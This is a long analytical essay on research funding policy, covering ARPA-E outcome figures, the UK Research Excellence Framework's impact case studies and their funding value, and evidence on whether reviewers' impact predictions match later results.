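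Similar problems affect the figures for ARPA-E. The Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026) reports that the agency has spent $4.21 billion on more than 1,700 projects, which have attracted nearly $15.2 billion in private investment. A few companies could account for most of that investment, and investors might have backed some of them anyway. An older ARPA-E booklet of successes is a little more informative about how often projects attract investors. It reports that 74 teams out of more than 580 projects, or about one in eight, had raised private money, though more than half of the projects were still running.

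Comparisons with other programs are better evidence, but the choice of measure matters. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2018) cites a finding that ARPA-E projects were five times more likely than projects in the Department of Energy's other research programs to produce both a patent and a publication. The department's Office of Science funds basic research, which tends to produce papers, while its technology offices fund applied work. ARPA-E funds a lot of work in between, so it would probably do well on this measure even if its managers were no better than those of the other programs.

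ARPA-E has reason to publicize its successes, since Congress decides its budget. Louis Schick, a member of the committee behind the 2017 assessment, thought it did too little to publicize them. According to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*, he called telling the public about successes a "vital part of its mission". Doing so may help an agency survive, but it would not help outsiders judge the model.

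These counts also miss slow successes. The National Academies cite gallium nitride, the material used in efficient blue light emitters, which took decades to have its full effect on lighting.

### Where the questions fit

The questions work best when someone can state the goal in advance. A battery researcher can promise a price per kilowatt-hour, but Galileo could not have set a test in advance for discovering the moons of Jupiter. Researchers doing exploratory work would have to invent a deadline and a test, and might then neglect a surprising result that did not help them pass. Unlike a written form, a good program manager can change the target when this happens.

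*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) argues that the ARPA model suits research with a defined mission, on early-stage technologies, in fields where the existing innovation system works poorly. Work on a theorem with no foreseeable use would not meet the first condition. In *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Jennifer Gerbi of ARPA-E warns that offices that deploy technology or set standards must be confident that what they release is ready for use.

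Asking every team what difference its work would make can also push each one to promise revolutionary results. Schick thought that ARPA-E tried too hard to make every project transformational, and that the word should describe only the agency's overall mission. The National Science Board similarly argued that societal benefits should come from the NSF's portfolio as a whole.

Applicants may also object to depending on one person's judgment. A program manager can fund an idea that a panel would reject, but can also reject one that every reviewer liked. Goldstein and Kearney note that programs may face complaints about fairness and transparency if they pass over the highest-scoring projects.

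Other agencies have still copied the model. The University of Rochester's *ARPA-H Heilmeier Catechism* (2024) shows that the list for ARPA-H, the US agency for high-risk health research, begins with the same seven questions as DARPA's. In 2021, The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors* described an original plan for the agency that also proposed limited terms and the freedom to start and stop funding at a moment's notice. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also relies on program directors, though a funder can adopt that structure without using Heilmeier's list.

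It is much easier to do the reverse and add the eight questions to an ordinary grant application. Applicants might write clearer proposals as a result. But their answer to "who cares?" is no different from an impact statement unless someone asks follow-up questions or checks their milestones.

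## Impact case studies in the UK's Research Excellence Framework

The REF assesses the impact that research has already had, so nobody has to predict it. Universities receive a larger share of a public research grant if panels rate that impact highly. The UK's four higher education funding bodies held the exercise in 2014 and 2021 and will hold it again in 2029.

### From case study to funding

A university makes a separate submission in each broad field where it does research, so one submission covers roughly one department. Its case studies go through four steps:

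1. The university counts the staff in the field, which determines how many cases it must submit. In 2014 it submitted about one for every ten staff.
2. It writes the cases. Each identifies research done at that university and an effect outside academia, and explains how one led to the other.
3. A panel of academics and people who use research rates each case from 1* to 4* for its reach and significance. Imperial College London's *Engagement and Impact* defines reach as the extent and diversity of the beneficiaries, and significance as how far things have improved for them.
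4. The panel combines these ratings with its ratings of the department's publications and research environment. The funding bodies use the result to divide the grant.

Case studies have gained weight since 2014. At first they decided only 16% of the total mark, as Kerridge explains in *Strong case study in a large submission could bring in £2 million*. The other 4% for impact depended on a statement of the department's approach, which the REF dropped in 2021.

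| | 2014 | 2021 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of impact | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Weight of case studies alone | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| Weight of publications | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| Minimum quality of the research behind a case | 2* | 2* | None |

The grant is now about £2 billion a year, so impact will influence roughly £500 million of it. The 2* threshold required the research to be of internationally recognised quality. In its guidance on case studies, REF 2029 (2025) calls this requirement burdensome and says it excluded valuable local research.

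For REF 2029, the research must date from 2008 or later, and the effect must have occurred between August 2020 and July 2028. The final framework, updated in November 2026, sets a submission deadline of November 24, 2028. Results will follow in December 2029 and affect funding from the 2030–31 academic year. A university could therefore receive funding in 2030 for work it did in 2008. This is a longer period than most funding rules allow, but it would still exclude a discovery like Green's solar cell, which took almost four decades to dominate its market.

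The most demanding rule is that the research must have made a "distinct and material contribution" to the impact, which means that without it the effect would not have happened or would have been significantly smaller. If the panel thinks the research fails this test, the case is unclassified and earns no funding. To judge what would have happened without the research, the panel uses an account written by the university seeking the funding.

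### What a top-rated case is worth

A worked example from Fast Track Impact, based on the 2014 rules, shows how impact ratings determine funding. A department of ten staff receives £50,000 for its impact, which the panel rated 20% at 4*, 20% at 3* and 60% at 2*. Impact rated 2* receives no funding, and 4* receives four times as much as 3*, so the 20% at 3* is worth the same as another 5% at 4*. The £50,000 is therefore equivalent to funding 25 percentage points of 4* impact at £2,000 per point.

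The department had to submit two case studies, each worth 40% of its impact score. At £2,000 for each percentage point rated 4*, a 4* case would bring in £80,000. A 3* case would bring in £20,000 and a 2* case nothing. Most of the department's impact was rated 2*, so its total impact funding was £50,000, less than one 4* case would bring in. Under the 2021 rules, each case would make up half of the impact score, and impact would carry more weight, raising the value of a point to £2,500. A 4* case would then bring in £125,000.

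Collett (2024) applied this kind of calculation to the actual grants for 2023–24 in "What is the value of 4* REF outputs and impact case studies". A typical 4* case brought in about £110,000 that year in medicine, science and engineering, and about £60,000 in the social sciences, arts and humanities. If the grants stay at that level for the eight years the 2021 results are likely to be used, the totals will be £880,000 and £480,000. By comparison, Kerridge estimates that a 4* publication brings in about £10,000 a year.

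Actual values vary widely around these typical ones because large departments submit fewer cases per head, so each of their cases counts for more. In general engineering, Collett found a tenfold difference between the largest and smallest submissions. In eight of the largest submissions across all fields, a single 4* case would bring in over £2 million in eight years.

If a 3* case still earns a quarter as much as a 4* case, turning a typical science case from 3* into 4* is worth £82,500 a year, which would cover a lot of editing. The University of Salford's *Impact Case Study Resource Fund 2019/20* (2019) justified internal spending on cases this way, with an estimate that a 4* case was worth at least £324,000 over the cycle. But the funding bodies are dividing a budget, so one university's gain reduces the others' shares, and if every university pays for good editing, none of them gains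 much.

Case studies may also influence the ranking of departments by more than their official 25%. In 2021 a department of ten submitted 25 publications and two cases. Suppose that departments are equally good and that ratings of single publications and single cases vary by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging reduces the variance of the publication score to 1/25 but that of the impact score only to 1/2. With weights of 60% and 25%, impact's share of the combined variance is:

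(0.25² × 1/2) / (0.25² × 1/2 + 0.6² × 1/25) = 68%

Real departments differ in the quality of their publications, which would lower this figure. Still, a small department's result can depend heavily on one or two ratings. After the 2014 results, Times Higher Education reported an analysis by the astrophysicist Seb Oliver that put the effective weight of impact above 25%, although its official weight was then 20%.

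### Only the strongest cases

Under the 2029 guidance, universities should choose their strongest examples of impact, which need not represent the department's research. A department of 100 researchers submitted about ten cases in 2014 and will need six in 2029. Several researchers can contribute to one case, but the cases will probably leave out most of the department's work.

The ratings therefore measure a department's best results, which can be a poor guide to its total impact. If six researchers in a department each helped 10,000 patients and the other 94 helped nobody, the department would have helped 60,000 patients. A second department whose 100 researchers each helped 5,000 patients would have helped 500,000, but the first would submit more impressive cases.

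Selection also favours large departments, even when their researchers are no better. If every researcher has a one-in-ten chance of having produced an outstanding impact, a department of ten has a 26% chance of having the two such cases it needs to get top ratings throughout. A department of 100 needs six and has a 94% chance of having them.

Universities chose which impact case studies to submit and had no reason to include their failures. More than 6,000 cases were published in each round. Research England and UKRI commissioned RAND Europe to study the 2021 cases as a picture of the impact of UK research. RAND's *What the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies Can Reveal About UK Research* (2023) describes the impacts as "rich and varied". The cases are good evidence of that variety, since even a selected example shows that a certain kind of impact is possible, but they can't show how often research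 has any impact.

Adding up the benefits can also overstate them, because several universities may claim the same impact if each contributed to it. If three universities cite a new treatment that saves hospitals £10 million a year, adding their figures would give a saving of £30 million a year.

### Cardiff's rehearsal

About 18 months before the 2014 deadline, Cardiff University held a mock assessment of its own impact case studies. Around 100 of its most senior academic and administrative staff spent two days on it, alongside prominent outsiders who acted as research users. The exercise took about 200 days of senior staff time before anyone had rewritten a case. Watermeyer and Hedgecoe silently observed the four panels and took notes for *Selling 'impact'* (2016).

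Reviewers marked down cases without precise dates and a clear sequence from research to effect, even when the story was strong, and made little allowance for missing records. Most researchers had only started keeping such records once the REF required evidence of impact, so authors had to reconstruct events from years earlier. The penalty for gaps gave them a strong incentive to make those events look tidier than they were.

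Reviewers were also strict about credit. One asked how much of the impact could be attributed to a professor who had worked with others. Watermeyer and Hedgecoe infer that authors had to play down their collaborators' roles to be fully believed. Some authors may well have concluded this, but a careful assessor should ask that question, and authors could answer it honestly by sharing the credit. The 2029 guidance requires authors to acknowledge other key research contributions.

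Presentation attracted the most discussion. One reviewer gave a case 1* and complained that it "undersells the research" and was "not cooked enough". Another gave 2* to a case "because the work is there", though its presentation deserved to be unclassified. The medical and science panels suggested bringing in communication specialists. But reviewers also disliked florid writing and cases that included every lecture the researcher had given. They wanted a story with enough evidence to convince a reader short of time.

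These discussions covered substance as well as style. Several reviewers refused to accept a researcher's seat on an advisory body as impact without evidence that the research had influenced the body's decisions. When another case cited a museum exhibit, one of them said the author would have to show how it had influenced visitors. These objections are sensible, and they could apply even to a well-written case.

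The REF included users from outside universities because they were supposed to know what research is worth there, but on the Cardiff panel they had little influence. Academics outnumbered them by about 12 to 1 and told them what they could count as impact. When one user treated media coverage as a sign of impact, the panel's chair replied that dissemination and engagement did not count. Watermeyer and Hedgecoe call the users' contribution largely ceremonial.

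The reviewers were guessing what the real panels would want, and some of their guesses were probably too cautious. They advised Cardiff to submit few cases based on public engagement, but some such cases did well in the actual assessment, including one on the physicist Brian Cox's media work. *Research Excellence Framework*, by the NCCPE, a national centre that promotes public engagement, reports that about half of all submitted cases featured such engagement.

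Watermeyer and Hedgecoe note that Cardiff scored highly for impact in 2014, and they take this as a sign that its reviewers thought much like the actual REF panels. Many of the reviewers later served on those panels. But Cardiff may have scored well because its research had a lot of impact, whatever the reviewers advised. The study is good evidence of how one university prepared, but much weaker evidence of how the REF awarded its marks.

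### How the real panels decided

The assessment panels met in confidence, so most of what outsiders know about their discussions comes from interviews. *The Evaluation Scale* (Derrick and Samuel, 2016) draws on interviews with assessors of health and medical research, held before the 2014 assessment began. Their views ranged from what the paper calls "quality-focused" to "societal impact-focused". Assessors near opposite ends of that range could read the same case study and disagree about what they were supposed to reward.

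In *The Evaluators' Eye*, Derrick uses interviews with assessors from the main panel for medicine, health and the life sciences to examine how they reached agreement. She describes how a dominant definition of impact formed within the panels. In her account, a case's score depended strongly on who the assessors were and how they worked as a group. Many had never judged impact before and fell back on a more familiar standard, scientific excellence. Derrick compares some of their shortcuts to groupthink.

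One reviewer at Cardiff had warned colleagues against "double-counting research". If the actual REF panels did this, they rewarded departments twice for excellent publications, and the impact score partly measured research quality, which the REF had already assessed.

Assessors need a shared definition to treat cases consistently, but it becomes a problem if it excludes real benefits or if another panel would have settled on a different one. Other interviews suggest that assessors did undervalue some kinds of benefit. In a 2018 study by Watermeyer and Chubb, a panellist admitted that assessors were more likely to overlook intangible evidence than concrete evidence. Another feared that impact came down to "so many words of persuasive narrative".

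Interviews can't show how many ratings these habits changed. Measuring that would require two panels to rate the same cases independently, and nobody appears to have published such a test for the REF. Watermeyer (2020) interviewed academics and users from the real panels and called knowledge of what shapes their judgments "impoverished".

### What distinguished high-scoring cases

The REF did not publish ratings of individual case studies, but Reichard, Reed and colleagues (2020), in *Writing impact case studies*, inferred some of them from the published results. If all of a department's impact was rated 4*, for example, each of its cases must have received 4*. They identified 124 cases rated 4* and 93 rated 1* or 2* from the 2014 round and compared their language. They also compared the content of 85 high-scoring and 90 low-scoring cases, most of them from the same set.

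High-scoring cases gave specific, large figures for reach and significance more often than low-scoring cases did. They linked research to effects more explicitly and expressed less uncertainty than academic writing usually does. In two of the four main panels they were significantly easier to read, though both high- and low-scoring ones tended to require a graduate's reading ability.

Reichard and colleagues conclude that implicit rules about style may have contributed to the scores. But many of these stylistic features depend as much on the impact as on the writing. For example, a researcher whose device is used in 40 hospitals can give specific details that aren't available to a researcher whose device is unused.

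Some of the other differences clearly concern evidence, and panels were right to reward them. High-scoring cases showed benefits that specific groups had already received, while weak ones more often relied on future benefits. Good cases also cited credible sources, such as official statistics, World Health Organization reports or testimonials from senior people in the National Health Service. The best causal accounts traced the effect back to the research and gave evidence for each link.

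Promotional language apparently did not help case studies much. Reichard and colleagues found that authors overused adjectives such as "excellent" and "fundamental", often without support, which may have made assessors suspect exaggeration. Promotional words are associated with success in grant applications, though. Perhaps they impress assessors less in case studies because assessors can ask about impact that has already happened.

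High-scoring cases were also longer in all four main panels. Dividing the published word counts by the number of cases gives an average of about 1,780 words for high-scoring cases and 1,410 for low-scoring ones. The space available was the same for both, so the simplest explanation is that there was more to report in the high-scoring cases.

The high- and low-scoring cases in the language analysis came from different mixes of fields. Education and sport science supplied 41% of the low-scoring cases but only 8% of the high-scoring ones, while medicine and the life sciences supplied 13% of the low-scoring cases and 35% of the high-scoring ones. Some of the apparent differences between good and bad cases could therefore be differences in how medical and education researchers write. Reichard and colleagues also made comparisons within main panels, which reduces the problem, but even within the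 social sciences panel, education and sport supplied 72% of the low-scoring cases and 27% of the high-scoring ones.

The language analysis also omitted 3* cases. The difference between 4* and 1* cases is likely to be mostly substance, while style would matter most where two cases have similar impact. The study therefore provides little evidence about the boundary between 3* and 4*, which matters a lot to an ambitious university.

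In a later blog post, *Rhetoric over substance*, Reichard (2024) defends the case studies against the charge that style matters more than substance. Her results are compatible with that defence, but they can't rule out that good writing earns a case study an extra star.

### What an audit can catch

A university must provide evidence of the impact it claims, which a grant applicant can't do because the impact hasn't happened yet. The 2029 rules allow up to ten external sources for each case, such as official reports or people who can confirm what happened. Most cases are also published, so a company can read what a university has claimed about it, which makes false claims risky.

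Assessors don't normally see the sources cited as evidence in a case study. They judge the case from up to 2,200 words of text, plus any charts, and aren't allowed to follow links to look for more evidence. The sources are used only for audits. The REF team will audit a proportion of cases, and panels can request further audits if something looks wrong. So although the rules require evidence, the rating depends on the university's description of it unless the case is audited.

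Suppose a university can inflate a 3* case into a 4* one, and a 4* case earns four times as much. If the only penalty is that the case becomes unclassified, exaggeration pays whenever the chance of being caught, p, satisfies:

4(1 − p) > 1

That is true for any chance below 75%. A university whose honest case would get 2* has even less to lose, since that case would earn nothing. Universities also care about their reputations, and staff may refuse to lie, so the real deterrent is stronger. But auditing a small share of cases would not be enough by itself.

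Audits are also better at verifying that a change happened than at establishing what caused it. An auditor can telephone a hospital and ask whether it adopted a treatment in 2022. Establishing that the hospital would have kept the old treatment without the university's research is much harder, because the doctors may not know. They may also be friends of the researcher and willing to overstate the research's influence in a supporting letter.

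The charge of rewriting history has most force when a change had several causes. Suppose a hospital changed its treatment after studies at three universities, a campaign by a charity and the arrival of a new director. One of the universities could describe its own study, give the date of the change and quote a grateful letter from the director. Even if every sentence were true, the reader would overestimate the study's importance. The 2029 guidance accepts that the route from research to impact is often indirect, unpredictable and accidental. But Reichard and colleagues found that high-scoring cases often simplified cause and effect, which gives anyone who wants a high score a reason to do the same.

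The REF doesn't require impact to have been planned, so a university can honestly reconstruct the story afterwards, even when the benefit surprised everyone. The account is misleading only if it exaggerates what the research contributed or leaves out other causes that mattered. This problem differs from exaggerated forecasts in grant applications, because a false REF case usually builds on at least some real event, while a benefit promised in an application may never come.

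Universities' statements about their research environment for the 2029 round have raised similar worries. According to Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls*, one professor expected language models to make the statements indistinguishable. Simon Green of the University of Salford thought misrepresentation would be hard to prove unless an audit found a very technical breach. Case studies are easier to check because they concern specific events and people outside the university, but Green's point also applies to their claims that research caused an impact.

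The REF team could estimate how common serious exaggeration is by thoroughly investigating a random sample of cases. Investigators would interview the supposed beneficiaries, including some the university had not suggested, and ask what else had led to the change. If they found serious exaggeration in 15 of 300 cases, the rate would be about 5%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. The sample would need to be random because audits requested by panels would mostly cover cases that already looked suspicious, and so would tend to miss well-written exaggerations.

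## Whether predicted impact matches demonstrated impact

If reviewers can predict impact, the proposals they rate highly for it should later produce more of the benefits that a good REF case study describes. Funders that score impact assume reviewers can do this, so it matters whether anyone has checked.

### What a fair test would need

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, state that a test of any screening procedure must include all the cases screened, or a random sample from the full range, and must use a valid measure of the outcome. A university testing its entrance exam, for example, would have to admit some applicants who had failed it.

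To test predictions of impact, a funder would first need to record a separate impact score at application. Even a score labelled "impact" may partly measure something else. Ma and colleagues found that Irish reviewers widely discussed scientific impact in a section meant for economic and social impact. A good test would therefore also include the science score, to show whether the impact score helps predict demonstrated impact beyond what the science score already predicts.

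The test would also have to follow rejected projects, because looking only at funded ones can be badly misleading. Suppose a funder marks science and impact out of five and funds every proposal with a total of at least eight. A project with 3 for impact needs 5 for science, while one with 5 for impact needs only 3. If better science also leads to more public benefit, the two projects may do equally well, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the impact score predicts nothing. Following rejected projects is difficult, though, because many never happen, and those that find money elsewhere are probably better than the average rejected project.

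Finally, the test needs time. The health research case studies that Adam and colleagues describe followed effects for 10 to 20 years. The NSF has asked about broader impacts since 1997, so it has plenty of proposals that old, but it never scored impact separately. The EU scored impact separately in Horizon 2020, but that program's first projects date only from 2014. The NSF could have people score its old impact statements now, provided they didn't know how the projects turned out.

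### The missing study

No published study appears to compare reviewers' impact scores with later benefits to society, even among funded projects. This is the largest gap in the evidence on impact requirements. *Ex ante evaluation of societal impact in research* points out that researchers have mostly studied impact after the fact.

The Dutch Technology Foundation STW, which funded application-oriented research and gave scientific quality and use equal weight, may have come closest to comparing predicted with demonstrated impact. Van den Beemt's CV lists a 1997 article on predicting the success of technology transfer in a Dutch sensor program, written while he was a program director at STW. *Quantifying the utilization of research* (van Caulil, Mombers and van den Beemt, 1996) cites a 1993 talk on whether peer review predicts the outcome of technological projects. Both titles concern technology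 projects, where success is easier to observe than a benefit to society at large.

*The effects of research grants on scientific productivity and utilisation* (2013), a later study of STW by the Dutch economic research institute CPB, used the cut-off in STW's scores to estimate the effects of winning a grant. In STW's open competition, it found no evidence that winning increased scientific output or use, with use measured by patent applications and articles written with industry. In programs on set themes, winners produced six more publications over four years, one of them with an industry co-author. This method compares applicants with nearly the same score, so it can't show whether a high score predicts more use than a low one.

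Ploeg and Zuijdam (2016), in *STW Evaluatie*, extended that work to 3,202 researchers who had applied, successfully or not, between 1996 and 2011. They had STW's scores for about 2,700 of them and measured results for up to eight years after an award. This gave them much of what a fair test needs, but they had no good measure of use. They warn that patents and articles with companies give only a limited picture of usefulness, and that averages would hide a few projects with very large effects. Their data also covered researchers rather than individual projects. One researcher had applied 42 times and won 21 grants, so a patent in that person's name could have come from any of the 21.

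Van Caulil and colleagues concluded that no satisfactory measure of research use existed. They suggested, as one remedy, describing what became of each project and having a jury sort the projects into five ordered classes. A jury that did this for a few hundred old STW applications, without seeing their scores, could provide the missing comparison between predicted and demonstrated impact.

### What NIH scores predict

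The largest study of whether review scores predict results measured scientific output. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published it in 2015, using more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. As Clancy explains in *What does peer review know?*, they compared projects in the same field and year whose leaders had similar credentials. Projects with better scores tended to produce more papers, patents and citations.

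NIH scores are percentiles, and lower is better. Grants with scores about ten points worse had roughly 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. Adjusting for applicants' earlier publications reduced the difference in citations only from about 20% to 15%, so reviewers apparently learned something from the proposal that the applicant's record didn't show. Lars Lefgren, an economist who was not involved in the study, told Science News that reviewers "do on average have a clue" (*A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*).

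Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and found the scores much less predictive. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half would have a better score than one from the less cited half only about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

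The two analyses differ less than their conclusions suggest. Part of the difference comes from the range of scores. Reviewers can easily tell a sound proposal from a seriously flawed one but still struggle to rank the sound ones, and Fang and colleagues had removed most of the easy comparisons. In both analyses, the very best scores stood out.

The rest of the difference comes from how they describe the size of the effect. Fang and colleagues found that each extra percentile point was associated with about 10 fewer citations. A ten-point gap would therefore mean nearly 100 fewer, a large difference given that the typical grant in their sample had about 128. Yet citations vary so widely between grants that this difference explains very little of the variation. A funder that chooses thousands of projects can benefit from a small average advantage, but it can't tell an applicant at the 12th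 percentile that the project at the 8th will turn out better.

Fang and colleagues suspected that part of the correlation was an artefact, because newer grants tended to have better scores and citation rates had risen over time. Li and Agha compared grants within the same year, which largely removes this problem. But two smaller NIH studies, which Fang and colleagues cite, found no correlation between scores and productivity. One covered just over 400 grants, too few to detect such a weak relationship reliably. The other covered 1,492, which should usually have been enough, so scores may predict productivity in some fields but not others.

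In *Past performance, peer review, and project selection*, Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff found that a Dutch research council could separate applicants with above-average publication records from those below average, but that its decisions among the better applicants were unrelated to their records. The study looked at past work, so it can't show whether the council predicted future work. *The predictive validity of peer review*, a literature review, concludes that peer review allows accurate decisions on average, though it also finds a tension between peer review and innovative ideas.

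None of this shows that reviewers can predict social impact, because NIH reviewers judged scientific merit and the outcomes were mostly scientific too. A paper can receive hundreds of citations from other researchers without helping a patient. Patents are somewhat closer to practical use, but a company may never make the patented product, and a change in nursing practice that saves lives may involve no patent. Li and Agha wrote that they would ideally have linked grants to health and survival.

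Social impact is probably harder to predict than scientific impact. NIH reviewers work in the field whose future they are predicting, and publications usually appear within a few years. Whether a hospital adopts a treatment also depends on its price, the competing treatments and the hospital's managers, and a biologist may know very little about these.

### Why most promising projects disappoint

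Even fairly good reviewers would be wrong about most of the projects they picked, because large impact is rare. Suppose 5% of projects eventually have a large impact. Reviewers flag 60% of those as promising, but also flag 30% of the rest. For 1,000 projects, the results would be:

| | Large impact | No large impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 285 | 315 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 665 | 685 |
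| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 315 flagged projects, or 9.5%, have a large impact. To raise that share to half while still flagging 60% of the high-impact projects, reviewers could flag only about 3% of the rest.

The flag is still useful. A funder that picked 315 projects at random would expect about 16 to have a large impact, and the reviewers picked 30. But they also rejected the other 20 projects with a large impact, and more than nine in ten of the funded applicants described a large benefit that won't arrive, though many of them may have been honest.

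These percentages are hypothetical because nobody has measured them for impact. If reviewers flagged 30% of both groups, the flag would be worthless, but the funder would still see a few successes and many disappointments. It could tell a useful flag from a worthless one only by tracking projects that reviewers had not flagged.

### Errors in looking back

Waiting for results avoids guessing but introduces other errors, one of which is delay. Ploeg and Zuijdam treated the fifth to eighth years after an award as the main period for results, because projects staffed by doctoral students start slowly and papers take time to appear. Benefits to society can take far longer, as they did with Green's solar cell. A funder that changed its criteria now and waited 15 years for evidence would not learn whether the change had worked until 2041, and would probably have changed the criteria again by then.

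Credit is also hard to divide. George Waardenburg, then chief scientist at the Dutch foreign ministry, discussed this in a lecture published in *Utilization of Research for Development Cooperation* (2001), a collection from the Dutch advisory council RAWOO. He drew on Carol Weiss, an American researcher who argued that studies usually influence policy by gradually changing the ideas that officials take for granted. Officials often make policy without a clear moment of decision, so they may be unable to name any study that changed their minds. A researcher who shaped their thinking over 20 years may therefore have less evidence to show an assessor than one whose report is cited in a footnote.

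Hindsight makes successes look more predictable than they were. In the example above, a researcher who studied only the 50 projects with a large impact would find that reviewers had flagged 60% of them, even if fewer than one in ten of all flagged projects succeeded. REF case studies have the same limitation because they leave out the failures.

Predictions of impact go wrong mainly because applicants don't know what their research will lead to, or because they exaggerate its benefits. Funders can check some exaggerated claims, but they have more trouble making up for what applicants don't know. *Works of fiction* (2020), an LSE blog post by one of the researchers behind the Irish study, argues that impact is even harder to judge in advance than afterwards, when delay and shared credit are already unsolved problems. This is usually right for a single project, since an assessor in 2040 can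 at least ask a hospital what it did with the research. But the same problems also make predictions hard to test, since a fair test needs a reliable record of who benefited.

Waardenburg cites a student's study that found the ministry's development directorate used only about half of the results of research meant for it. The deciding factor was whether the directorate itself had conceived the research. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single directorate and a result can be used without benefiting anyone. Still, before research begins, reviewers may learn more by asking who wanted it than by asking what it might achieve.

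### Whom each method can reward

A researcher starting her first laboratory has no past impact to show. A funder that trusts its reviewers' predictions can pay her when she needs the money, whereas payment for demonstrated impact goes to people whose work has already succeeded. The REF reduces this disadvantage by paying universities, which can spend the money on new researchers, but universities with few past successes have less to spend.

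When funders pay for results, nobody has to predict where those results will come from. Rewarding past impact would have recognised Karikó and Weissman's work once vaccines used messenger RNA, but too late to pay for their experiments. Paying for results might also reward luck. If ten equally good teams try ten approaches and one happens to work, paying that team more doesn't help the funder find the next success.

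### Combining the two

One compromise is to pay in stages, which Carnehl and colleagues emphasise as an effective way to promote productive use of the money. A National Academies report on peer review describes NSF grants to small businesses that work roughly like this. The first phase establishes a project's scientific, technological and commercial merit, and the second develops it up to a demonstration. The company must then find other money to bring it to market.

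In the earlier example, suppose the funder gives each of the 315 flagged projects $100,000 for a pilot. A later review passes 80% of the projects that will have a large impact and 20% of the others. That leaves 24 high-impact projects and 57 others, so almost 30% of the remaining projects will have a large impact. Each of these 81 projects then gets another $900,000, which brings the total cost to about $104 million, or $4.4 million per high-impact project. Giving all 315 projects $1 million at the start would cost $10.5 million per high-impact project.

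The saving from staged payment depends on the second review being much better than the first, which is more plausible for battery research than for work on a theorem. Staged payment would probably also push researchers toward projects that show early progress.

Funders could also require impact predictions only for certain programs. According to Social Science Space, judging impact in advance seems most useful for programs with specific, short-term goals, such as work with a manufacturer on a particular product. Applicants for these programs can submit something close to a business plan, with patents or licences as the stated aim.

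Reviewers could judge what researchers have committed to doing. *An openness framework for ex ante evaluation of societal impact of research* treats a proposal as a promise and suggests checking whether its activities connect the research to users and fit together across the project. LSE's *Future impact* (2020) similarly focuses on how firmly a proposal commits researchers to producing usable knowledge. Having involved a hospital in framing the research question is a stronger commitment than planning a workshop for the final month, which is easy to cancel. This approach would make statements easier to judge, but reviewers would still not know how large the benefit might be.

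Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that the funder then choose among them at random or according to its priorities. They note that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. A lottery could also provide the missing test of whether impact scores predict actual impact. A funder could score the scientifically sound proposals for impact, then randomly draw equal numbers of high and low scorers. Because both groups would be funded, any later difference in impact could not come from funding only the high scorers.

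If reviewers were as good as in the example, the funder would need to follow about 210 projects from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 5% of the awards the NSF makes in a year, though someone would still have to determine the projects' outcomes 15 or 20 years later.

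## Whether impact requirements changed what scientists study

Even if reviewers can't predict impact, an impact requirement could do some good by changing what researchers propose. A chemist who knows she will have to describe a use for her work might choose a more useful question. But she could satisfy the funder more easily without changing her question, and most of the evidence doesn't distinguish between these two responses.

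### Four ways to respond

Suppose the chemist studies how gases bind to a porous crystal, and her funder starts asking about benefits to society. She could respond in four ways:

| Response | What she does | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an outreach activity | Runs the same experiments and offers a workshop for schools | A budget and records for the workshop, with an unchanged research plan |
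| Relabeling the project | Runs the same experiments and calls them carbon capture research | New words in the summary, with the same methods and samples |
| Choosing a nearer application | Keeps the crystal but tests it on power station exhaust instead of pure gases | New test conditions, and perhaps a partner in industry |
| Changing the question | Drops the crystal and studies battery materials | Later papers with different methods and references from her earlier ones |

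A researcher can relabel her project in an afternoon or run a workshop in a few days. Testing exhaust may require new equipment, and moving to batteries means entering a field where she has no reputation. She will probably choose the easiest response that the funder accepts, so she has little reason to change her research if relabeling or outreach is enough.

A study of which response is most common would need full proposals and later papers from the same researchers, before and after a rule began. It would also need a comparison group of similar researchers not subject to the rule, because scientists change topics for other reasons too. Nobody appears to have published such a study for any of the main systems.

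A funder can also change what gets studied by choosing different applicants, even if no researcher changes topic. Detecting this would require looking at rejected proposals as well as funded ones.

### How add-ons leave the topic alone

The NSF accepts both added activities and benefits from the research itself as broader impacts. INFORMS (2018), a professional association for operations research, describes a workshop that proposed classifying these impacts as intrinsic, direct or extrinsic, depending on how close they are to the research. The workshop also proposed classifying them by how soon the benefit would arrive, which would help identify researchers who had chosen a nearer application.

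A study of 300 NSF nanotechnology awards from 2013 to 2017 used a similar scheme. It searched the abstracts for inclusive impacts, such as benefits to marginalized communities, and found them in 109 awards. In 102 of these, the inclusive impact was directly related to the research but not intrinsic to it. Nearly all of those (99) concerned the participation of women and underrepresented minorities in science. Only 9 of the 109 had an inclusive impact that was intrinsic to the research. (The groups overlap slightly.)

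A cheap water filter for villages without treatment plants would be an intrinsic impact of this kind. Recruiting more women to a team that develops aircraft coatings would be a direct impact, and it wouldn't require any change to the coating. Of the 109 awards, 100 are not evidence that nanotechnology had turned toward the needs of poor communities.

The study found that 235 awards had impacts that maintained the status quo or mainly helped advantaged groups. Some of these may have been very useful to the general public, so the figure of 9 doesn't mean that only 3% of the awards supported useful research. The study also didn't compare these awards with ones from before 1997, so it can't show whether the criterion led to any of the nine. But it does show how researchers could offer many inclusive activities without changing what their laboratories studied.

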